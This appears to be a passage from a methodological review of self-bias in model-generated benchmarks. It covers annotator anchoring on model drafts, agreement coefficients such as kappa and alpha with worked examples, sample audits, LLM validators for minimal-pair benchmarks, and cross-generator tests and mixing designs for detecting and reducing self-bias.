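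Scoring rationales against a reference written by a model can create self-bias even when every answer is correct. The earlier formula for matching answer keys applies, with routes to the answer in place of answers. Suppose every item has two valid routes, and the model that wrote the reference takes route A 80% of the time. When tested, it matches its own reference in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Another model that takes route A only 30% of the time matches in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Both models reason correctly every time, but the first gets a 30-point lead. Recording several routes, or having a person judge each step on its merits, would remove most of that lead.

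### Model drafts that people correct

Writing solutions to Olympiad problems from scratch is slow and requires rare skills, so Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write drafts for people to correct. The questions in OMIBench come from competitions and existing benchmarks, so the model had no part in writing them or their answers.

The model wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and a program kept those that ended in the known answer. If none did, the model received the reference solution or the answer and tried again. The program also dropped very short explanations and ones that only restated the question or answer.

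Annotators then saw the problem, the correct answer, any official solution and the drafts. They checked the logic, the calculations and whether any steps were missing. They could make minor edits, revise the draft substantially or rewrite it, and were instructed to choose the "least intrusive" option that gave a good result. If they were unsure whether to revise or rewrite, they were to rewrite when the draft's structure was a serious obstacle.

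The annotators were unusually well qualified. They were graduate students or experts with competition experience, whom Chen and colleagues trained to at least bronze-medal level. They also had to match an expert's judgements on at least 80% of a 30-item test. A second person audited each problem, and a senior reviewer settled serious disagreements. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.86 for the correctness of the annotations.

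These precautions should catch most errors in the drafts. They are less likely to remove valid reasoning that is characteristic of Gemini, because annotators are instructed to leave a good draft mostly alone, so the finished rationales probably contain a fair amount of Gemini's approach. This doesn't affect the benchmark's ordinary scores, which depend on final answers, but it could favour Gemini models if someone used the rationales to score reasoning steps.

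It is unclear how much work the drafts saved. The paper's main text gives a reduction of about 20%, while an appendix gives 60%. The two figures may refer to different parts of the process, since the 20% figure appears next to the description of the step in which the model receives the answer.

The same procedure would be risky for a benchmark whose answer key also came from a model. If the key were wrong, the program would discard every correct solution and keep those that repeated the error. Suppose the model gives the key's wrong answer on only 10% of attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so the annotator would usually see a wrong key with a fluent argument for it. In the remaining cases, the model would receive the wrong answer and an instruction to justify it.

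An annotator who writes a rationale from scratch has to interpret the question independently, and so might reach a different answer. An annotator who is given a draft has to find the flaw in a finished argument. For auditing generated items, rationales written from scratch are worth the extra work. Correcting drafts makes more sense when reliable people have already established the answers and the rationales only need to explain them.

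### Anchoring on a model's suggestions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote solutions without drafts, so nobody can tell how much anchoring affected OMIBench. Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that anchoring is common but varies with the material.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the answers of people who labelled objects in pictures, usually with a proposed label in view, with a small set from people who saw no proposal. On some datasets, people leaned towards the proposed label, depending on how ambiguous the objects looked and how distinct the categories were. On others, the proposal had little or no effect. A statistical correction reduced the bias by up to about half, but it works on label frequencies, and there is no obvious equivalent for a paragraph of reasoning.

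People who edit a draft heavily may still be influenced by it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) examines how people edited a model's division of videos into labelled segments. They accepted 24% of the segments unchanged and moved the boundaries of 65%. But the paper points out that they may have been adjusting the model's structure, and might have divided the videos quite differently on their own. Likewise, an annotator can correct every line of a draft solution and still keep its approach.

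People are also poor judges of their own anchoring. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with community conversations, suggested labels pulled people towards the model's choices. Most groups with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better than people who worked alone, but they failed basic comprehension questions about as often. Neither asking annotators how sure they are nor testing their comprehension would therefore reveal the anchoring.

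Beck and colleagues varied the accuracy of the AI's readings on the first three screens of their emissions task to test whether people become more watchful after seeing a model make mistakes. The variation made no difference to how people judged the next seven tables. Showing annotators a few bad drafts at the start is probably not enough to keep them alert, at least in routine work of this kind.

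A model can influence annotators' reasoning without suggesting an answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) proposes a chatbot that questions annotators about their labels, because live discussion between people is expensive. Its questions might well make annotators think harder, but they also determine which considerations annotators revisit. If the chatbot runs on the model that generated the benchmark, its questions may never address an assumption built into that model. Having annotators write down their reasons before talking to the chatbot would at least leave a record of what changed.

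### When annotators consult a chatbot

Annotators can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer and explanation as their own. The benchmark's builder then believes that a person solved the item independently, when the solution may have come from the model that generated the item or a closely related one.

This matters most for wrong keys. In the earlier example of ten wrong keys, the generator repeats seven of the errors, and checkers who work alone find eight. An annotator who copies the generator's answers finds only three, because the other seven match the key. If annotators copy for 40% of the items, they find 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 wrong keys on average. The number left in the benchmark doubles from two to four, and most of these are errors that the generator repeats.

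A chatbot from another company would do less damage, since its errors overlap less with the generator's. It might find faults that people miss. But its explanation still wouldn't show that a person can follow the intended reasoning.

The main explanation for McDonnell and colleagues' result is also weaker now that workers can use chatbots. In 2016, a worker who wanted to cheat had to search the page for a convincing excerpt. A current model can find one in seconds, or write a specific and fluent rationale for almost any answer. An empty rationale of this kind is harder to recognise than the trivial, repetitive explanations that Nangia and colleagues found.

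Benchmark builders can check whether annotators are copying from a chatbot by including items that the generator is known to answer wrong in a particular way. Annotators who work without a chatbot will sometimes make the same mistake, so a single match is weak evidence. But if one annotator gives the generator's wrong answer on eight of ten such items, and colleagues do so on only one or two, that annotator has probably been using a chatbot.

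## What annotator agreement measures

Builders measure agreement between annotators because they usually have no list of correct judgements to compare the answers with. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, Artstein (2017) explains that if different people reach different judgements, the process is unreliable and its results can't all be correct, but that agreement alone doesn't prove the results correct. Two annotators who copy from the same chatbot, for example, will agree on nearly every item, so a builder who doesn't know about the copying could report excellent agreement for a check that involved no human judgement.

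### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, which can be very high when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein gives the example of texts totaling about 19,000 words, of which only 200 describe the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text.

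Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the rates at which the two annotators use each label and adding the products gives Pₑ. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

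α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can give some disagreements more weight than others. For quality scores from 1 to 5, a builder might use the squared difference between two scores as the weight, so that scores of 4 and 5 add 1 to the disagreement and scores of 1 and 5 add 16.

The choice between these measures depends mostly on how the builder collected the judgements. The table is based on a guide by James (2026), *Counting on Consensus*.

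| Measure | Number of annotators | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Any set of categories, as a plain description |
| Cohen's kappa | Exactly two | Unordered categories, with both people judging every item |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more | Unordered categories, with the same number of judgements for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories or scales, including data with missing judgements |

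Alpha therefore suits online work, where each person may judge only a few items. James describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people sort every item into unordered categories, but the measures differ slightly. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each person's label rates, while alpha pools them. If one person rejects 2 of 100 items and another rejects the same 2 plus 12 more, kappa is 0.22 and alpha is 0.19. *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics, concludes that the difference rarely matters in practice.

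### Two people filtering 100 items

Suppose two people independently check the same 100 generated items and each rejects 8, which matches the discard rate in KNOT. The table compares a case where four of their rejections overlap with a case where only one does.

| | Four shared rejections | One shared rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 4 | 1 |
| Only one rejects | 8 | 14 |
| Both accept | 88 | 85 |
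| Percentage agreement | 92% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.05 |

In both cases, each person rejects 8% of the items and accepts 92%, so chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46 in the first case and (0.86 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.05 in the second. The 86% agreement in the second case is about what two people would reach if each rejected eight items at random.

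If each person had rejected half of the items, an agreement of 92% would have given a kappa of 0.84. Some researchers regard this sensitivity to the mix of labels as a flaw and call it the kappa paradox. Artstein and Poesio argue that the low values are justified, because when one label is very common, people can agree often without being able to tell the categories apart. The test is then whether they agree on the rare label. They show that kappa in that case is roughly the share of one person's rare labels that the other person also gave. That share is 4/8 in the first case and 1/8 in the second, and kappa is a little lower than each. Agreement on rejections is the right thing to measure for a filter, since a filter only rejects items.

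Gwet's AC1 is a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently so that it stays stable when labels are unbalanced. It would be 0.91 and 0.84 in the two cases above. Both values look reassuring, even though the checkers agreed on only one rejection in the second case. A builder who prefers AC1 should at least publish the counts of shared and unshared rejections alongside it, since they are arguably more informative than any of the coefficients.

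Kappa is also imprecise when rejections are rare. With 100 items and four shared rejections, its standard error is about 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.8. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every coefficient, since a single figure looks more exact than it is.

### Agreement and kappa in published data

The same pattern appears in real annotations. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a model to score reasoning for social bias. GPT-4o mini produced the training labels by marking each step of a rationale as biased or unbiased. Three members of the research team checked these labels by labelling samples of 100 steps themselves. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

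| Pair | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | 86.05% | 0.69 | 56% |
| Annotators 2 and 3 | 87.50% | 0.43 | 78% |
| Annotators 1 and 3 | 91.07% | 0.71 | 70% |
| Annotator 1 and GPT-4o mini | 70.87% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Annotator 2 and GPT-4o mini | 80.85% | 0.36 | 70% |
| Annotator 3 and GPT-4o mini | 74.29% | 0.07 | 72% |

Annotators 2 and 3 agreed slightly more often than Annotators 1 and 2, but their kappa was much lower because chance alone would have produced 78% agreement. GPT-4o mini agreed with Annotator 3 on nearly three quarters of the steps, which was barely better than chance.

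These kappas are probably quite imprecise. If both members of a pair had labelled the same 100 steps, the percentages would be whole numbers, so the pairs must have compared other numbers of steps. For example, the simplest fraction that gives 91.07% is 51 out of 56.

Kappa can be negative even when raters rarely disagree by much. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports ratings of the form of summaries. The ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so they gave almost no information about whether the raters could tell a good summary from a bad one. The negative kappa therefore doesn't show that the raters were careless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives percentage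 agreement alongside kappa and alpha to help readers tell whether a low score reflects ratings concentrated in one category or careless raters.

### Consistent annotators can be wrong

High agreement can show that the criteria are clear enough for different people to apply them the same way, and that another team would probably make similar judgements. This property, called reliability, is separate from validity, which requires the judgements to be correct.

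Suppose 10 of 100 items have wrong answer keys. Two checkers both reject the three items with obvious errors and accept the rest. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but seven wrong keys remain in the benchmark. Two other checkers each find five of the wrong keys, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the items and their kappa is −0.05. If the builder discards every item that either checker rejects, no wrong keys remain.

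The builder could not know from the second pair's judgements alone that all ten rejections were right, because two careless checkers would produce a similar kappa. But the example shows why a high kappa is no substitute for checking rejected and accepted items against a source, or for planting items with known faults.

Annotators with similar backgrounds are especially likely to share errors. James warns that a uniform group of experts may agree strongly while amplifying its members' shared biases. Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two annotators, which makes it less likely that they all misread the instructions in the same way. But more annotators won't help much with errors that most people would make.

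People can also apply a criterion consistently but give it the wrong meaning. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in data on human preferences between AI replies. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings, but they won't measure emotional support or practical usefulness. Likewise, checkers who all take "difficult" to mean "long" could agree perfectly on which questions to keep.

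Agreement doesn't show even reliability unless the annotators work independently from written instructions. Artstein and Poesio exclude judgements that people reached by discussion or majority vote, and they are wary of long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the project is for. A builder can still settle disputed items by discussion, but should calculate agreement from the judgements people made beforehand. Anchoring on the same model draft can also inflate agreement, even when annotators work separately.

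Reusing test items while revising the instructions has a similar effect. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) developed labels for kinds of reasoning that may lead a model to a biased answer. Two of them labelled 12 examples, revised the instructions and relabelled the same 12. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.82 for "overthinking" and from 0.25 to 1.00 for using outside knowledge of the topic. Clearer instructions may have caused part of this improvement, but the annotators had also seen the examples before. For one label, kappa was undefined because neither annotator had any positive cases. They then labelled 100 more examples independently, which is a better test.

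An overall coefficient can also be high when reliability is low for some kinds of item. Artstein describes a project in which four people rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that tried to answer the question, but 0.10 for deliberately evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell good answers from evasions but could not consistently rank the evasions. Checkers of generated items might similarly agree on which are gibberish but disagree on nearly all the plausible ones. A builder should therefore calculate agreement separately for different subjects and levels of difficulty.

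None of these coefficients can detect self-bias, because they use only annotators' judgements. Suppose a builder rewrites every passage in a style that suits the generator, without changing any facts. Each annotator may accept and reject the same items as before, so kappa would not change. But the generator's score might rise by five points while other models' scores stay the same. Only a comparison of model scores on the two versions would reveal this.

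### Cut-offs and words such as "substantial"

Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Computational linguists have often followed a stricter convention, in which 0.8 or more is good and 0.67 to 0.8 allows only tentative conclusions.

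Verbal descriptions of agreement can mislead readers even when the figures are available. Hall and colleagues call the agreement between GPT-4o mini and their human annotators "substantial", based on an average match of 75%. But the average kappa was 0.23, which is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. Ramineni and colleagues cite the same work as an example of relying on labels with low agreement.

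Ramineni and colleagues dropped labels for which the kappa between their model judge and human annotators was below 0.3. The judge matched the human labels for "unresolved" reasoning in 77% of cases, but they dropped that label because its kappa was 0.07. They kept the label for outside knowledge of the topic because its kappa was 0.30, even though the judge matched the human labels in only 64% of cases. They also dropped "missing logic", which had a kappa of 0.18. With about 100 examples, the difference between 0.18 and 0.30 could easily be due to chance. Excluding unreliable labels is sensible, but it means they couldn't test whether missing logic contributes to biased answers.

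A universal cut-off is also unsuitable because some tasks are harder than others. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reports that coefficients are typically between 0.2 and 0.4 when people judge whether online comments are toxic, and between 0.3 and 0.5 when they say which version of a product they prefer. A cut-off of 0.6 would rule out most such data, although the disagreement may be genuine.

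They propose repeating the annotation with another group and comparing agreement within and between the groups. Their cross-kappa, κₓ, works like kappa but only compares judgements from different groups. They then divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group:

normalized κₓ = κₓ / √(agreement within X × agreement within Y)

Suppose the coefficient is 0.4 within each of two teams that check generated items. If it is also 0.4 between the teams, the normalized value is 1. The task is hard or ambiguous, but the teams seem to judge it the same way. If the coefficient between the teams is 0.1, the normalized value is 0.25, which suggests that the teams apply different standards. The released benchmark would then depend heavily on which team the builder hired.

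This is more informative than a fixed cut-off, but it requires a second round of annotation. Like ordinary kappa, it also cannot detect errors that both groups share.

### What disappears when only agreed items remain

Benchmark builders often keep an item only if several annotators agree on its answer. Gill and colleagues, for example, required two out of three to agree. This filter removes many faulty items, but also good ones that are hard for people.

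Suppose a benchmark has 150 easy items and 50 hard ones, all with correct answer keys. Each of three annotators answers 98% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent. If the builder keeps only items that all three answer correctly, about 141 easy items and 17 hard ones remain. The share of hard items falls from 25% to 11%. If the builder instead keeps items that at least two annotators answer correctly, the share falls only to 21%.

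When a builder removes items that annotators disagree on, high agreement on the remaining items partly reflects that selection. A builder could raise agreement by discarding every difficult question, but the benchmark would then be less useful for comparing strong models. Agreement figures should therefore cover all the items that people checked, including those later removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related concern that removing items with high disagreement from preference data can exclude complex cases. In one of their tests, excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some inconsistent answers reflect no real opinion, so the change may well have improved the data, but it was too large to treat as routine cleaning.

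For benchmarks with a single correct answer, what happens to an item should depend on why annotators disagreed about it. If the question has two defensible answers, the builder should repair or remove it. If one annotator made a mistake in a long calculation, the item is probably worth keeping. Written rationales help distinguish these cases.

### Reading a sample audit

Annotator agreement does not measure how many faulty items remain. An audit of a random sample of accepted items can estimate that number directly, although a small audit gives only a rough limit.

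If a share p of a large benchmark's items is faulty, a random sample of n items has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no faults. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after a clean audit of 100 items, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, which would be 150 faulty items in a benchmark of 5,000.

If an auditor finds no faults in a sample, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. To bring that limit down to 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 items and find no faults. If the auditor finds 3 faults in 100 items, the best estimate is 3%, but the upper limit is about 7.6%.

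The limit is slightly lower when the sample is a large part of the benchmark. Even so, a clean sample of 50 items from a benchmark of 200 can't rule out 10 faulty ones.

These calculations assume that the auditor notices every fault in the sample. If the auditor caught only 31% of them, as Beck and colleagues' workers did with conceptual errors, a clean sample of 100 would be compatible with a fault rate of about 9.5% instead of 3%. Having two people audit the same items helps only if they miss different faults.

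The sample also has to be random. The formula doesn't apply if the builder picks items that look typical or audits only those that one annotator found easy. It doesn't cover the generator's bias in style or subjects.

### Model validators that agree with people but miss rejected labels

Because human annotation is slow and expensive, some benchmark builders use language models to check items and cite the models' agreement with people as evidence that the checking works. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) shows that this evidence can be badly misleading.

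One study examined benchmarks made of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. One sentence in each pair is supposed to be acceptable and the other not, and a model scores a point if it assigns a higher probability to the sentence that is supposed to be acceptable. The English set, BLiMP, had 348 pairs with judgements from about 20 people each. A set in Quebec French, QFrBLiMP, had 1,693 usable pairs with judgements from 12 native speakers.

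Tang and Qu counted a pair's label as rejected if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Only 19 BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 French ones (6.6%) had rejected labels. A rejected label can still be correct, since the judges may speak a different dialect from the one the benchmark builder had in mind.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna acted as validators. Each model chose the better sentence in every pair and, in a separate test, rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner. A fourth validator was the majority vote of the three models' choices. For comparison, Tang and Qu formed human panels of one, three and five judges and scored both panels and models against the remaining judges, reshuffling the judges 1,000 times. The next table shows the results for BLiMP, without the majority vote.

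| Validator | Agreement with the other judges' majority | Share of rejected pairs found | Share of flagged pairs that people had rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Models rating each sentence | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

When choosing between sentences, all three models agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9 to 20% of the rejected pairs, while a single person found 47%. Their agreement was high because most of the labels were good. A program that always chose the intended sentence would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs and find none of the rejected ones.

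When the models rated the sentences separately, they found more rejected pairs but also flagged many more good ones. The best model validator (Gemini's ratings) reached an F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table, of 0.254, compared with 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for three. Kappa is close to F1 when rejections are rare, so reporting kappa would have revealed the problem that was not visible in percentage agreement.

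With only 19 rejected pairs, these comparisons are uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between the best model validator and three people runs from −0.304 to 0.150, so the planned test on BLiMP was inconclusive. The French results are in the same direction, with 0.366 for the best model validator, 0.304 for one person and 0.409 for three.

Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it. No model did much better than a single judge. They write that the models' F1 was never higher than a single judge's, but in their own figures the best model scored slightly higher, at 0.244 against 0.239 in English and 0.321 against 0.304 in French.

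#### Effects on scores

The second part of the study tested whether the validators' mistakes affect benchmark scores. It ran ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both tests. Before scoring any of the models, Tang and Qu chose Gemini's ratings as the main filter. This filter flagged 364 pairs whose labels people supported, 341 of them in French.

The tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these pairs than on the supported pairs that the filter accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). The gap appeared for all ten models and all seven validators. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred a sentence with the word "copinages" to one with the English loan "plugs". Six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the "copinages" sentence.

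Part of this gap exists because pairs that anyone disputes tend to be hard. Supported pairs were also 13.7 points harder for the tested models when one human judge flagged them, and 21.7 points harder when a majority of three did. In this comparison, the gap for Gemini's ratings was 5.8 points larger than for one person and about the same as for three. When the validators chose between sentences, they flagged about as many pairs as three people did, but the gap was 6 to 9 points larger. This suggests that the validators' errors overlap with the tested models' errors more than human errors do. Tang and Qu suggest that the models learned from similar text, but did not test this.

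Removing every pair that the main filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. Human filtering also raised scores, because models do badly on pairs whose labels people rejected. In English, the models' average score was the same after model filtering as after human filtering, but in French they scored 3.4 points higher after model filtering. People rejected 112 French pairs. The model filter removed 85 of those and kept 27, but it removed 426 French pairs in total.

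At most two of the 45 pairs of tested models changed order in the rankings between the unfiltered, human-filtered and model-filtered versions. A filter of this kind therefore makes models look closer to mastering grammar than they are, but has little effect on their ranking.

Tang and Qu then fixed the validators, filter and analysis before repeating the study with 756 pairs from a Dutch benchmark. People had rated sentences one at a time instead of choosing between two, and by this measure 38 pairs had rejected labels. Supported pairs that the main filter flagged were 13.4 points harder for the tested models, with an interval from 5.4 to 21.1. Filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did.

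The Dutch results confirm that model filters remove hard but valid items, but they are weaker evidence that model filters do so more than people do. For six of the seven validators, the difference from a single human rater could have been due to chance, and model filtering and human filtering again gave almost the same average score. The evidence that model filtering inflates scores more than human filtering therefore comes mainly from Quebec French, where the validators may know local usage less well.

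The study uses models to validate existing sentence pairs, not to write questions, and none of the validators were among the ten tested models, so it doesn't measure self-bias. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a generator that screens its own questions discards good ones that it finds hard. Tang and Qu recommend sending the items that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them. They also recommend reporting how many human-rejected items the model flags, which requires human judgements on at least some items that the model accepted.

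## Tests and design choices that address the remaining bias

Self-bias is a property of model scores, so a builder has to compare scores to find it. The most direct test uses a comparison set of items that people wrote for the same task. The generator and a rival model answer both the generated and the human-written items, and the builder checks whether the generator does better against its rival on the generated ones.

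### Comparing the gaps

Suppose the two models get these scores.

| | Human-written items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 70% | 82% |
| Rival | 70% | 75% |
| Gap | 0 points | 7 points |

Both models do better on the generated items, which suggests that those items are easier. But the rival gains only 5 points and the generator gains 12. The estimated self-bias is the difference between the gaps:

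(82 − 75) − (70 − 70) = 7 percentage points

A self-bias of seven points could reorder many leaderboards, but the difference could also be due to chance. If each set has 500 items and the models' answers are independent, a score p has variance p(1 − p)/500. The four variances add up to 0.00151, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% margin of about 7.6 points. The 95% interval for the self-bias runs from −0.6 to 14.6 points and includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. Halving the margin would take 2,000 items in each set.

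A paired analysis takes less work than writing more items. Both models answer the same items and tend to fail the same hard ones, so their answers are not independent. The uncertainty in the gap comes from the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 20% of each set, the margin of error falls to about 5.5 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 12.5. The same scores would then be evidence of self-bias, though its size would still be very uncertain.

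*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) shows how much pairing can help. The benchmark has 240 items on whether a software version satisfies a constraint such as ">=2.0, <3". Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.8%. If the two models' answers were independent, the margin of error on this 3.8-point gap would be about 5.7 points, but a paired test still found Opus significantly better.

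The human-written set is usually smaller, so its size limits the precision of the whole test. With 150 human-written items and the same 20% disagreement, the margin of error would be at least 7 points no matter how many items the generator wrote.

The two sets also have to be comparable. If the builder removes ambiguous questions from only one of them, as Gill and colleagues did, the filter may change the gap. The models also should not have seen the human-written items in training.

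Differences in difficulty between the two sets of items are harder to avoid, and they distort gaps measured in percentage points. Suppose the generator scores 70% on the human-written items and the rival 60%, so the generator's odds of a correct answer are about 1.56 times the rival's. If that ratio stays the same on easier generated items where the rival scores 85%, the generator will score about 90%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, which looks like a bias against the generator when there is none. Repeating the comparison with odds is therefore worthwhile whenever the sets differ much in difficulty.

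### Using several generators

Even a clear result from comparing one generator with one rival model may only reflect something unusual about the rival. Testing more rivals reduces this risk, and having several models write items lets the builder check whether each model has an advantage on the items it wrote.

Chen and Liu used a design of this kind. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 items from the same prompt, and another 60 came from the official tests of the software tools. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and kept an item only if two independent programs agreed on the answer. This makes wrong answer keys unlikely, so any self-bias would have to come mainly from the choice or wording of the items. The table gives accuracy in percent.

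| Model | Official tests | Items from its own company's model | Items from the other two models | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3 | 90.0 | 86.9 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 84.4 | 81.7 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.8 | 79.4 | 74.7 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 84.4 | 74.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 80.6 | 72.2 | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 70.0 | 83.9 | −13.9 |

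GPT-4.1 did 10 points better on its own family's items, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few items (p ≈ 0.10). Gemini did about 14 points worse on its own items, which was significant (p = 0.02). Chen and Liu conclude there is no significant self-favouritism.

Neither figure is good evidence about self-bias, because each compares a model only with itself. Suppose Gemini's items were 15 points harder for every model and no model had any self-bias. Gemini would score 15 points lower on its own items than on the others. Every other model would score 7.5 points higher on its own items, because Gemini would have proposed half of the rest. The actual differences are −14 for Gemini and between +3 and +10 for the others, so difficulty alone could explain most of the table. Chen and Liu recorded which model proposed each item, so they could check this by comparing the gaps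 between models on each proposer's items.

People wrote the official tests, but they are a poor comparison set here because they are public and scores of 93 to 99% leave little room for a gap.

### When there is no human-written set

A benchmark builder can estimate self-bias by having two models each write a set of items and answer both sets. The builder takes the first model's lead over the second on the items the first model wrote, then subtracts its lead on the items the second model wrote. Differences in the models' ability and the sets' difficulty roughly cancel, leaving the sum of the two models' self-biases.

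*MentalBench* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric diagnosis, has the scores needed to check whether models do better on items from their own family. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B each answered items from all three families. Gemini scored 0.437 on Gemini's items and 0.428 on average on the others. Gemini's items were probably just easier, because GPT-5.1 and Qwen also scored higher on them, by 0.010 and 0.014. GPT-5.1 trailed Gemini by 0.067 on GPT's items and by 0.070 on Gemini's, so the two models' self-biases add up to only about 0.003.

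Like peer rankings, this kind of cross-check cannot detect a bias that all the generators share. Even a small human-written set would help detect such a bias.

A benchmark's builder can also leave the generator and related models out of the ranking. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build and grade a Bemba translation benchmark for three weaker open models. All three benchmarks ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third, although GPT-4.1's gave Qwen somewhat lower scores. The three ranked models differed clearly in quality, so this doesn't show that the method would work for models of similar quality.

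### Mixing generators in SILENCER

Yuan and colleagues designed SILENCER to reduce self-bias without human help. It has four steps:

1. **Pooled attributes.** Each generator lists possible topics and other attributes for the questions. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges the best entries into the list it will use.
2. **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
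3. **Label calibration.** All the generators answer each question with their reasoning. The model that wrote the question compares the answers and decides whether to change its key.
4. **Weighted mixing.** The final benchmark draws more items from some generators than from others.

The weights start out equal. The program scores every model on the mixture, then measures how closely the scores on each generator's own benchmark correlate with those mixed scores. It gives more weight to generators whose benchmarks agree more with the mixture, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. The mixture stands in for a human-written benchmark. Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting by each model's estimated self-bias or by its accuracy, but those weights tracked the true self-bias less well.

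Human-written benchmarks served only to measure the results. The correlations in the table are between models' scores on the generated benchmarks and their scores on the human-written ones.

| Version | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language understanding: self-bias | Language understanding: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.1205 | 0.786 | 0.0802 | 0.682 |
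| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.1002 | 0.837 | 0.0517 | 0.715 |
| With equal mixing added | 0.0218 | 0.922 | 0.0076 | 0.795 |
| With weighted mixing instead | 0.0140 | 0.939 | 0.0011 | 0.834 |

The fixes to individual items removed only about a sixth of the self-bias in mathematics and a third in language understanding. Equal mixing then removed more than three quarters of what was left.

Mixing items from several generators seems to reduce bias mainly by dilution. If a model has an advantage of 0.100 on its own items and none on the others, writing a third of the benchmark gives it an overall advantage of 0.033. Yuan and colleagues report 0.031 in a separate test that mixed three generators equally. With seven generators, the same calculation gives 0.014, and they report 0.008. Most of the biased items presumably remain, but they favour different models.

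This suggests that checking items one at a time is a weak way to remove self-bias, though the experiment is not a fair test of human checking. Label calibration raised the accuracy of the answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so roughly seven in eight of the wrong keys remained. People who answer blind should find many more of them. But even perfect keys would leave the generator's subjects and style in place, while mixing also reduces the effect of those.

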